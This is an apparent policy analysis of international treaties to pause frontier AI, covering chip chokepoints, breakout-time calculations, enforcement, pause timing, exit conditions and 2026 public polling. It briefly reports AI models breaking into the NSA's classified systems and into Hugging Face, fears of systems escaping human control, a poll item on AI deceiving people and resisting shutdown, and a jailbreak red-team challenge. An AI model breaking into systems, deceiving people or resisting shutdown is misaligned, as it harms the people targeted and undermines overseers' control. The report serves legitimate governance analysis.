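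That condition about efficiency is demanding. Fithian thinks GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. If training became 3 times as efficient every year, after ten years the same job would take 59,000 times less computation (3^10), and two of those chips could do it in the same few months. For a cheater to still need even 1,000 chips after a decade, efficiency could multiply by no more than about 1.6 a year. A halt might slow progress that much by weakening the incentive for research, but the estimate of a decade seems to require either such a slowdown or removing nearly all the old chips.

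Inference-only chips would take time to design and produce. Until they are available, states would have to register existing chips and make sure that nobody used them to train models. Fithian acknowledges that the tools for this are still in development, but he is optimistic because a violator would have to pretend for months to be using 100,000 chips for something else, which is very hard.

Building a model into a chip has drawbacks too. If the model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, fully correcting it would require replacing the chip. Eichengreen and his co-authors also concede that companies with approved models could become "privileged monopolists", and they want regulation to limit those companies' market power. On the other hand, a pause would remove the main commercial objection to these chips, which is that today's frontier models go out of date too quickly to justify them.

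#### How strong are the chokepoints?

The plan relies on a few suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from few places. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* adds that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, intended mostly for use if China invades Taiwan. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that stopping production of new AI chips would be "simple".

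Checking compliance would be simple outside China. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's best machines, but they have several hundred that use an older technology, deep ultraviolet light. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) predicts that these machines will be able to print millions of high-end logic dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, in 2026. Huawei would then package the dies into AI chips. The think tank CNAS (2025) reports that 70% of ASML's 2024 sales of its most capable deep ultraviolet machines went to Chinese buyers.

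The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) gives a lower estimate. It cites researchers who think that a change in US export policy would let China buy just under a million of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. The two estimates may be compatible, because dies are only one component of a chip and Huawei's chips can use more than one die. On either estimate, China would be behind but could still make chips. The US and its allies could slow a Chinese programme by withholding machines, mirrors and chips, but stopping it would require China to monitor its own factories and let others check.

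### Breakout time and the Iran deal

Breakout time is how long a violator needs between starting to cheat and succeeding. The concept is familiar from the nuclear deal that Iran made in 2015 with the US, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran would need two or three months to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Iran agreed to remove about two thirds of its uranium-enriching centrifuges and give up nearly all of its enriched uranium. That lengthened the estimate to at least a year, which would give other governments time to notice a violation and respond.

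An AI agreement could set its limits in the same way. Suppose a violator wants to match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, using hidden chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. Suppose also that training becomes 3 times as efficient every year. The table shows how long the training run would take.

| Hidden chips | Starting when the agreement begins | Starting a year later | Starting two years later |
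| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 10,000 | 19 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 100,000 | 58 days | 19 days | 6 days |

Satellites would probably find the largest of these clusters but might miss the other two. At the start, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would leave more than the year that negotiators wanted in Iran's case. Two years later, the same cluster would leave two months, unless governments had slowed the efficiency gains or found more of the hidden chips.

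The comparison with uranium is imperfect, mostly in ways that make AI harder to police. Nobody knows how much training produces a model that could escape human control, whereas physicists know how much uranium a bomb needs. A capable model can also help researchers build the next one, while enriched uranium does not help engineers enrich more. And a violator could start from an existing model and need much less than a full training run. This is a particular weakness of a conditional treaty, which lets companies approach the danger threshold before it stops them, so the breakout time is shortest when the halt begins.

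A Chinese developer that violated a halt might advance more slowly than its recent record suggests, because there would be no new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods.

#### Why the Iran deal collapsed

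The Iran nuclear deal broke down after the US withdrew, not because Iran deceived inspectors about the limits. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to them when President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected that key restrictions would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and its breakout time later fell to a week or two by American estimates. In June 2025 Israel and the US bombed its nuclear sites.

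Good verification did not protect the Iran nuclear deal from a change of government in Washington. An AI agreement could be even more fragile. The Iran deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme but not America's, whereas an AI halt would restrict the most valuable industry in the US. A new president who disliked the halt would therefore have more to gain by leaving the agreement.

### Sanctions and force

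Scher and colleagues would first encourage states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused could face economic sanctions and visa bans, and would be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If none of this worked, the draft's supporters would "disrupt" the development of superintelligence. Scher's talk includes destroying infrastructure among the possible measures.

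Sanctions work well against a country that has few chips and needs to import more. They work less well against a hidden cluster, because they usually take months or years to hurt, and a violator with 10,000 chips might by then need only two months to complete the banned training. The proposal therefore includes measures beyond sanctions.

Destroying data centres could start a war. A small country might not be able to retaliate, but China and the US both have nuclear weapons, and an attack on either could lead to a war that kills far more people than most AI accidents would. The attacker could also mistake a permitted data centre for a violation, because one that serves a chatbot looks much like one that trains a new model. The US made a similar mistake in 2003, when it invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that did not exist.

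Scher bases his case for enforcement on the argument that an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat and might accept that others would act to stop a cheater. A credible threat of enforcement could then deter violations without being carried out. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction will also accept some risk of war to prevent it.

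The reply depends on governments sharing the belief behind it. A government that expected to control its superintelligence would see the threat as an attempt to keep it weak, and would have good reason to hide or defend its data centres. Force might therefore help against a small state that the US and China both opposed, but it is a poor way to hold those two to an agreement with each other. Eichengreen and his co-authors rely instead on each side knowing that if it cheated, the agreement would break down and the other would resume training, so it could lose more later than it gained at first. This penalty is much safer than an air strike, but imposing it also ends the pause.

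The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that a treaty would achieve much. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more countries have acquired them since. The article credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to acquire them. That may be right, but nuclear weapons have still spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. This record offers little reassurance to supporters of a halt, who believe a single superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

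A conditional treaty would make punishment harder to justify. Exceeding a compute cap is a fairly clear violation, but if a state refused to stop a model because its own institute had found it safe, other states would have to impose sanctions, or worse, over a disputed test.

### What states would need, and when

An outright halt begins when the agreement takes effect, so it has only one column in the table.

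| Requirement | Conditional treaty, at signing | Conditional treaty, when the halt begins | Outright halt, from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | A register of large clusters and tracking of new chips | A check that nobody has moved or hidden chips | The same register, extended to small clusters |
| Training | Registration and audits above the compute threshold | An end to the runs that the finding covers | An end to all runs above the cap |
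| Access to models | Shared or foreign access during training | Continued access, to confirm that work has stopped | Access to the code and data of smaller monitored runs |
| Dangerous weights | Security good enough to prevent theft | Control or deletion of every copy | Little, if the halt comes before anyone trains a dangerous model |
| Use of chips | Reports from cloud companies and data centres | Proof that chips are not training, or a shutdown | The same proof or shutdown, for as long as the halt lasts |
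| Legal powers | Laws that let a government order a halt | An order within days | A ban in force everywhere |
| Penalties | Agreement on what happens if a state rejects a finding | Action against a state that disputes the evidence | Action against a state that exceeds the cap or stays outside |
| Cost to companies | Audits and some loss of secrecy | Idle chips and unfinished models | No larger successors to current models |

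## When a pause should start and how it could end

Governments would have to set up inspections and legal powers early for either kind of pause, but they could still disagree about when the halt should begin. Participants in the 2023 debate that produced the idea of a "surgical" pause disagreed about this timing, even though they all thought AI was dangerous.

### The case for waiting

A surgical pause can last only as long as the leading developer's head start. If the developer uses up six months of that lead while its models are still fairly harmless, it will have less time to pause when they become dangerous. A later pause should also be better informed, because governments would know more about what the models can do, and easier to agree on, because companies would not have to give up anything they already do.

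Supporters of waiting also expect safety research to be more useful later, when researchers can test their methods on the models they are worried about. According to Astral Codex Ten, Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause, argued that work done before such models existed, like Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan, another participant in the debate, replied that Bostrom had got some things right, including roughly where modern research was heading. The blog's author asked a few safety researchers, who said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4, so the lack of more advanced models was apparently not limiting their research.

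Bostrom has since made his own argument for a late pause, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls this kind of position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he is 65, so people who care about those alive today can still disagree about when to pause.

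#### Putting numbers on the trade-off

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models when a pause does the most good. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. If nobody slows down, it ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe over those 18 months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Some of the risk builds up each month that a powerful model is in use, and some comes from each step to a stronger one. Safety research lowers both, and its findings also reduce the risk from later models.

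On these assumptions, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the very start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Research done early makes all later development safer. During a late pause, people are still living with a dangerous model, and little development remains to benefit from the research. A pause that begins after month 16.7 makes things worse.

Waiting is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from weaker models also go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. Even then, the chance of catastrophe is 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% for a pause at the start.

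This result favours an early pause, meaning one that starts the day AI can automate software engineering. It counts against delaying a surgical pause until the last few months before AI overtakes human experts. It doesn't show whether a pause in 2023 would have been wise, because the early pause here would start long after GPT-4.

### Catching up afterwards

A pause on training does not stop companies from buying chips. Unless the rules also limit chip production, developers will restart with much more computing power than they had when they stopped. Participants in the 2023 debate called this a compute overhang and worried that progress would then come in one jump, leaving less time to find the faults in each generation of models before the next arrived.

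Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed doubles when compute quadruples. After a year's pause at the start, developers would therefore resume at twice the original speed. Development that would take 18 months without a pause would then take about 11, so a 12-month pause would delay the final result by about 5 months (12 × log₂(2^1.5 + 1) − 18).

In the model, the faster restart makes the world slightly safer because people spend less time living with each dangerous system. The 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing during it. But this result assumes that taking a step twice as fast doesn't make the step more dangerous. People who worry about an overhang think it does, and if they are right, the pause could increase the risk.

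A treaty could prevent the jump by limiting how fast developers restart. After a one-year pause, a company with four times as much compute as before could keep to its original schedule by using an eighth of it for research, instead of half. It could use the rest to serve customers or for safety work. Inspectors would then have to check how the company divided its compute, which is harder than checking that a data centre is switched off.

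Political pressure could also make the jump happen sooner. If the US noticed that China was catching up, it might end the pause early and use all its accumulated chips at once. Belrose expected such pressure to make a gradual restart difficult.

### The case against waiting

Nuclear arms control began after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons could do. Superintelligence might not produce a comparable event that leaves people time to respond. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) therefore urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti also rejects the slower pace AI companies were proposing, because it "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat".

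That second claim is too strong unless safety research achieves nothing in the extra time. If it does achieve nothing, limits on research compute that delay the final result by a year raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's model, because people live with each dangerous AI model for longer. Across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, similar limits lower that chance by 15 to 71 percentage points.

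Governments may also disagree about what a warning means. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 reply to Miotti, accepts that AI could help design a deadly virus, but argues that the same AI could help develop vaccines and that holding AI back could deprive people of the tools they need against other disasters. A government that took this view might see a dangerous capability as a reason to continue development.

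#### Did the warnings of 2026 produce binding limits?

In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because it could carry out cyberattacks. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an earlier essay by Miotti in Persuasion, describes what followed. The head of the National Security Agency said Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The Trump administration then set up voluntary reviews of models before release. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version called Fable 5, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both.

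The export controls were binding, but they restricted who could use finished models and did not limit the training of new ones. Anthropic released more commercial models in September and November.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the main political response was new bills. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the US and Britain proposed bans as fears grew about powerful systems escaping human control. On 8 September, British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would prohibit superintelligence in Britain and require the country to promote an international ban. The American ban was still a proposal on 19 November, when Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) attacked it. Companies halted some training during these months, but did so voluntarily.

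Supporters of waiting expected that evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop, and to some extent it did. Legislators proposed bans within two months of the break-in. The warnings also came before any catastrophe, so in that sense they were not too late. But none of these measures limited training, and a timely warning is of little use if governments respond with voluntary reviews.

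Miotti takes the events of the summer as a reason to ban superintelligence now. Those events are at least as good a reason to write triggers into law in advance, since no government had promised to do anything if an AI system broke into a company. An immediate ban would also be politically harder to pass than a trigger. If an actual break-in did not persuade governments to limit training, forecasts of something worse may not either.

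### If eight months pass before the halt

Even with a treaty in force, governments would need time to act. Suppose an early test sets off the trigger. AISI's full sequence of tests takes six to eight weeks, and under MIRI's draft, states have 120 days to find their chip clusters. If these steps happen one after the other, and the parties spend a little over two months disputing the result and issuing orders, eight months would pass before development stops everywhere. Inspectors already in place could make this much faster.

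Developers elsewhere would keep improving their models in the meantime. One measure of this progress is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that the best model completes about half the time. METR has reported that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and every 89 days since 2024. The table assumes that it keeps doubling every seven months, four months or 89 days, so during a delay it grows by a factor of 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

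| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven months | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Four months | 1.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 89 days | 2 times | 6.6 times | 17 times |

If the best model could do a day's work when the trigger was met, the best model eight months later could do about 2 to 6.5 days' work.

The danger would not necessarily grow 2.2, 4 or 6.6 times. A model that completes longer programming tasks may be no better at making a virus, and its safeguards may still work. But a small improvement could greatly increase the danger if it gave an attacker the one skill they lacked. The table also assumes that nobody slows down before the formal halt, though OpenAI's partial pause in August shows that a company might.

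The calculation does affect where negotiators should put the trigger. Suppose they want development to stop before models can do 40-hour tasks. With an eight-month delay and a four-month doubling time, the trigger would have to be at 10 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would have to be at about 6 hours, and it would be harder to argue that models so far below the danger level are a reason to stop. An interim halt on suspicion would allow a higher trigger by shortening the delay.

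An outright pause would also take governments months or years to negotiate. That delay would do less harm if they began well before any model was dangerous. If they waited for a crisis to create the political will, they would face the same problem as under a conditional treaty, but without inspectors already in place.

### What should end a pause

Critics of pauses fear that a temporary halt could become permanent. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to bans on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering that governments introduced as temporary measures and then kept. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a more than 50% chance that civilisation would end or be in steep decline within a century. Someone who believes this could support a short pause but fear a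 permanent one.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such an agreement could end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a compute cap, and that they would raise it in steps, which would also reduce the jump at the end. A good exit condition would do well on four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** it reflects whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper.
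- **Verifiability:** the parties can agree on whether someone has met it.
- **Sovereignty:** a government can still leave if its view of AI changes.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

Finke considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The table gives Finke's ratings of seven types of condition.

| What ends or relaxes the pause | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
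| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
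| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The ratings for an absence of incidents seem too high. People would still be using today's models during the pause, and a year without incidents from those would be weak evidence about stronger ones. Finke also notes that someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause incidents on purpose, and that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer was responsible for an incident.

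#### Deciding that AI is safe enough

Progress in safety and preparedness is the most accurate condition, but someone has to define it. MIRI's draft refers to an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and to strong controls on misuse and a cautious global development project. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, wants Britain to lead a moratorium with exit conditions like those in the Statement on Superintelligence, which include scientific consensus.

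A council of experts could decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. But governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more cautious, and they would be reluctant to hand over the decision. The treaty could instead list specific problems for researchers to solve, such as proving mathematically that a system will stay within set limits. Many developers think nobody can do this for advanced AI.

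A practical test would be easier to set, but an unsafe model could also pass it more easily. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten questions. They often succeeded on individual questions, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test might have lifted the pause just before the second showed that the protection was inadequate.

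#### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends starting the pause before settling its exit condition, since nobody can write a good one yet. The parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions during the first five years. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

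The plan has a precedent in the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the ozone layer before they knew which chemicals to restrict. Countries agreed on the restrictions two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would put restrictions before research, because AI advances too quickly for governments to do the research first.

If a pause expires after five years unless governments vote to extend it, disagreement favours those who want to resume. A government that wanted to restart development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension, and let the pause lapse without showing that AI was safe. Companies that expected this could spend the last year preparing to resume. Requiring a vote to end the pause, instead of a vote to extend it, would remove the incentive to stall, but some governments would probably then refuse to sign.

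### Leaving early

None of the treaties Finke reviews specifies what must be achieved for it to end. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave early, and three of them show what can happen in that case.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships until the end of 1936, and any party could end it then by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Several countries had already broken the treaty or worked around it, but the notice requirement meant that the other navies knew two years in advance when it would end.

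The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date. The US or the Soviet Union could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The US left in 2002 because the treaty prohibited defences that President George W. Bush wanted to build against terrorists and hostile states. Russia had no power to reject these reasons as insufficient.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause that requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and withdrew in 2003. Many governments still do not accept that the withdrawal was valid, but that did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

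An AI treaty with such a clause would therefore let each government decide what counts as extraordinary. The notice period would matter more than the wording, because it determines how long the others have to respond. Finke's four-month period is based on the fastest known construction of a frontier data centre, so that if a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. The stricter exit terms in MIRI's draft, which include 12 months' notice, guard more against a country that leaves. The four-month figure also assumes a high compute cap. Under MIRI's much lower cap, an outsider could use an existing cluster to finish a training run above the cap in days.

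Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined. No country could then leave legally, but either the US or China could still break the agreement and resume training at any time if it was willing to accept the consequences.

### How long could a pause last?

The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A also lasts five years. In that plan, the US and China make an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks whether two rivals could keep such an agreement for that long. This is difficult because their stocks of chips keep growing while their models stay the same, so cheating would give an advantage sooner each year.

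In the main example, a country that is six months behind and cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it starts cheating a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, it needs only 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to detect cheating would catch it in time if it started on the first day, but not if it started a year later.

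Frequent inspections cost money, and with Gan's illustrative costs and benefits, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months. Each month the leader needs to restart its programme shortens the period by about four months.

Two equally advanced countries would have less time. Suppose a cheater wins once it has secretly made as much progress as 12 months of full-speed work would have brought at the start of the pause. On Gan's assumptions, a cheater that starts *d* months into the pause would need 17.3 × ln(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)) months. That is 3.9 months if it starts two years into the pause, and about 16 days if it starts five years in.

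This is close to a worst case, because the cheater uses all its computing power in secret and that power doubles every six months throughout. Inspectors who count chips would make secret use on that scale very difficult, and a limit on chip production would prevent the doubling. A five-year pause between close rivals probably needs both measures, while a cap on training alone might be enough for a pause of a year or two.

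The condition for ending a pause also has to cover both countries, so agreement that the leading country's AI is safe would be a poor reason to let everyone restart. In Gan's example, a two-year mutual pause with safety research leaves a 7% chance of global catastrophe, compared with 80% if both countries race. But the 7% assumes that the first country to finish developing advanced AI can protect everyone from the other's. Without that assumption, the risk after the same pause is 79%, because the second country still has to get through the dangerous stage.

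### Where the two designs meet

A conditional pause with a low enough trigger works as an immediate halt. The magazine Reason makes a version of this complaint about the Sanders and Casar bill, arguing that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by its sponsors' own account. Either kind of pause, conditional or unconditional, can end when developers show that they can continue safely.

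The designs still differ in what happens when the parties cannot agree about the evidence.

| Design | Result of a deadlock |
| --- | --- |
| Conditional pause, before the trigger | Development continues |
| Conditional pause, after the trigger, if developers must then prove safety | The halt continues |
| Outright pause until there is consensus on safety | The halt continues |
| Outright pause on Finke's terms | The halt continues for five years, then development resumes |

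A low trigger does not remove this difference, because someone still has to determine that a model has met it. Until then, a company or government can keep training by disputing the tests. Under an outright pause, disputing the tests only prolongs the halt, so those who want to build more powerful AI have a reason to help settle the question. If the pause has a fixed end date, that reason weakens as the date approaches.

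## What the public supports

Most Americans favour a pause on advanced AI when a pollster proposes one, and most also favour regulation that would let development continue. Voters in a June 2026 survey for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had to choose between the two, and they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by about three to one. This is the best evidence that the public leans towards a conditional approach, but it is a single survey by a think tank, and it had no question about a trigger for a pause.

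### Pausing until there are rules

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a poll of American adults from the summer of 2025. The firm told respondents that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place. Among respondents, 67% supported the pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Only 36% of respondents strongly supported it.

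The pause Verasight asked about would be unconditional and would last until new rules were in place. The wording makes it about as easy to support as a pause can be. Verasight described it as temporary and as an idea from experts, gave no argument against it, and limited it to systems that many people probably thought did not exist yet. People who mainly wanted regulation could also say yes, because the proposal included it.

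Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found similar support for the Sanders and Casar bill in September 2026. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% of likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI, according to the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Voters who wanted only one of these had to decide whether to accept both, so the poll shows that the package is popular but not how many people would support each part separately.

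### Halting until AI is shown to be safe

In autumn 2025 the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which published its Statement on Superintelligence the same month the results came out. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) distinguishes "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled experts at a wide range of tasks, from "superhuman" AI, which would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

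The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought developers should never build superhuman AI or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette found that 30% thought nobody should ever build it, which leaves about 34% who would allow it once it was proven safe. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% said not until it was proven safe.

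An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, which is close to the outright design, also drew 64% support in the survey. But 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% of respondents supported both (73 + 64 − 100). Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software were also more popular than the pause. A campaign group can accurately report that nearly two thirds of Americans support an immediate pause, and an AI company could use the same survey to argue that Americans prefer regulation.

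Some respondents seem to have agreed with almost anything. Among people who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can do, the pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development. The highest scorers were the most cautious, and 72% of them opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. A high score partly measures awareness of the dangers, because the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. The gap therefore may not mean that people want more caution once they understand AI.

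Bryson Gillette carried out another survey, of 1,000 registered voters, at the end of September 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is not directly comparable with the earlier 64% because the samples and questions were different. It also does not show whether those opposed would accept superintelligence if it were proven safe.

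The highest figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's June survey, in which 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8% disagreed. *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions. The survey did not show respondents an argument against this statement. Disagreeing meant rejecting the idea that people should control a powerful machine, so even 8% disagreement is surprising.

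### Slowing down without stopping

News organisations mostly ask about the pace of development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended two days later found that 55% thought slowing down would be good, 13% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Fortune's *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, AP-NORC poll finds* (2026) reports that in AP-NORC's October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

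Slowing down is not quite the same as either a conditional or an unconditional pause. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations of models is closer to "slow but don't stop." People who say that AI is moving too fast might accept that wait or either kind of pause, or they might only want the government to prepare better.

Support for slowing down is also not new. In August 2023, 72% of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest by an advocacy group, reports 66% support for slowing down in an Ipsos poll from March 2026. In the same poll, 76% felt that people need to keep up with AI's advancement, which means many respondents want AI to slow down but still expect to have to adapt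 to it. The three questions differ too much to show whether support has declined, but the results don't suggest that the break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 created a new majority for slowing down.

Polls that repeat a question give a better idea of the trend, and they show modest increases in concern. Quinnipiac (2026) found that the share of adults who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September 2026, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

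The table gives the dates and samples of the main polls.

| What people considered | Pollster and dates | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A temporary pause until stronger regulations exist | Verasight, 30 July to 4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | 67% for, 16% against |
| A bill with a temporary pause and a permanent ban | Data for Progress, published September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | 68% for, 25% against |
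| An immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | Bryson Gillette, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | 64% for |
| Nothing smarter than humans until companies can show control | AI Policy Institute, 10 to 11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Companies building superintelligence | Bryson Gillette, end of September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 58% against |
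| Slowing or stopping development | CBS News, 16 to 18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Slow it, but don't stop it |
| Whether slowing down would be good or bad | Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | 55% good, 13% bad |

### A ban or safety standards?

A yes-or-no question about a pause leaves people to imagine what would happen without one. The AI Policy Institute's survey specified the alternative, and the answers changed dramatically. Respondents chose between three policies, two at a time:

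- **No regulation:** users are responsible for anything illegal they do with AI, and the companies that make it face no additional rules.
- **Guardrails:** companies must meet safety and security standards for their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and against AI escaping human control.
- **Ban:** building anything more powerful than today's systems is illegal "for the time being", until more research proves that such systems would be safe.

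| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The ban is an outright pause that would end only with proof of safety, much like the treaties that would halt frontier development at once. It won easily when the only alternative was no regulation, with 63% preferring it. When people could choose guardrails instead, at least two-thirds of that group no longer chose the ban. The AI Policy Institute seems right to conclude that people who chose the ban mainly did so to avoid leaving AI unregulated.

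Majorities in both parties preferred guardrails to the ban (64% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans). But guardrails are not quite a conditional pause, because the question does not mention a halt, and a respondent could reasonably have imagined a fine for companies that broke the rules. Other questions come closer to the system of testing that a conditional treaty needs. Respondents favored mandatory government review before release over voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and a formal process similar to the one for new drugs over a lighter approach by 68% to 20%. Both questions concern the release of finished models, and a treaty that could interrupt training would go further.

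Most people who preferred guardrails also agreed that nobody should build AI smarter than humans without showing that they can control it. At least 48% of the sample must have held both views (82 + 66 − 100). These views are compatible if people distinguish between the next ordinary model and one that surpasses humans, because the ban would stop both, while the statement about control concerns only AI smarter than humans.

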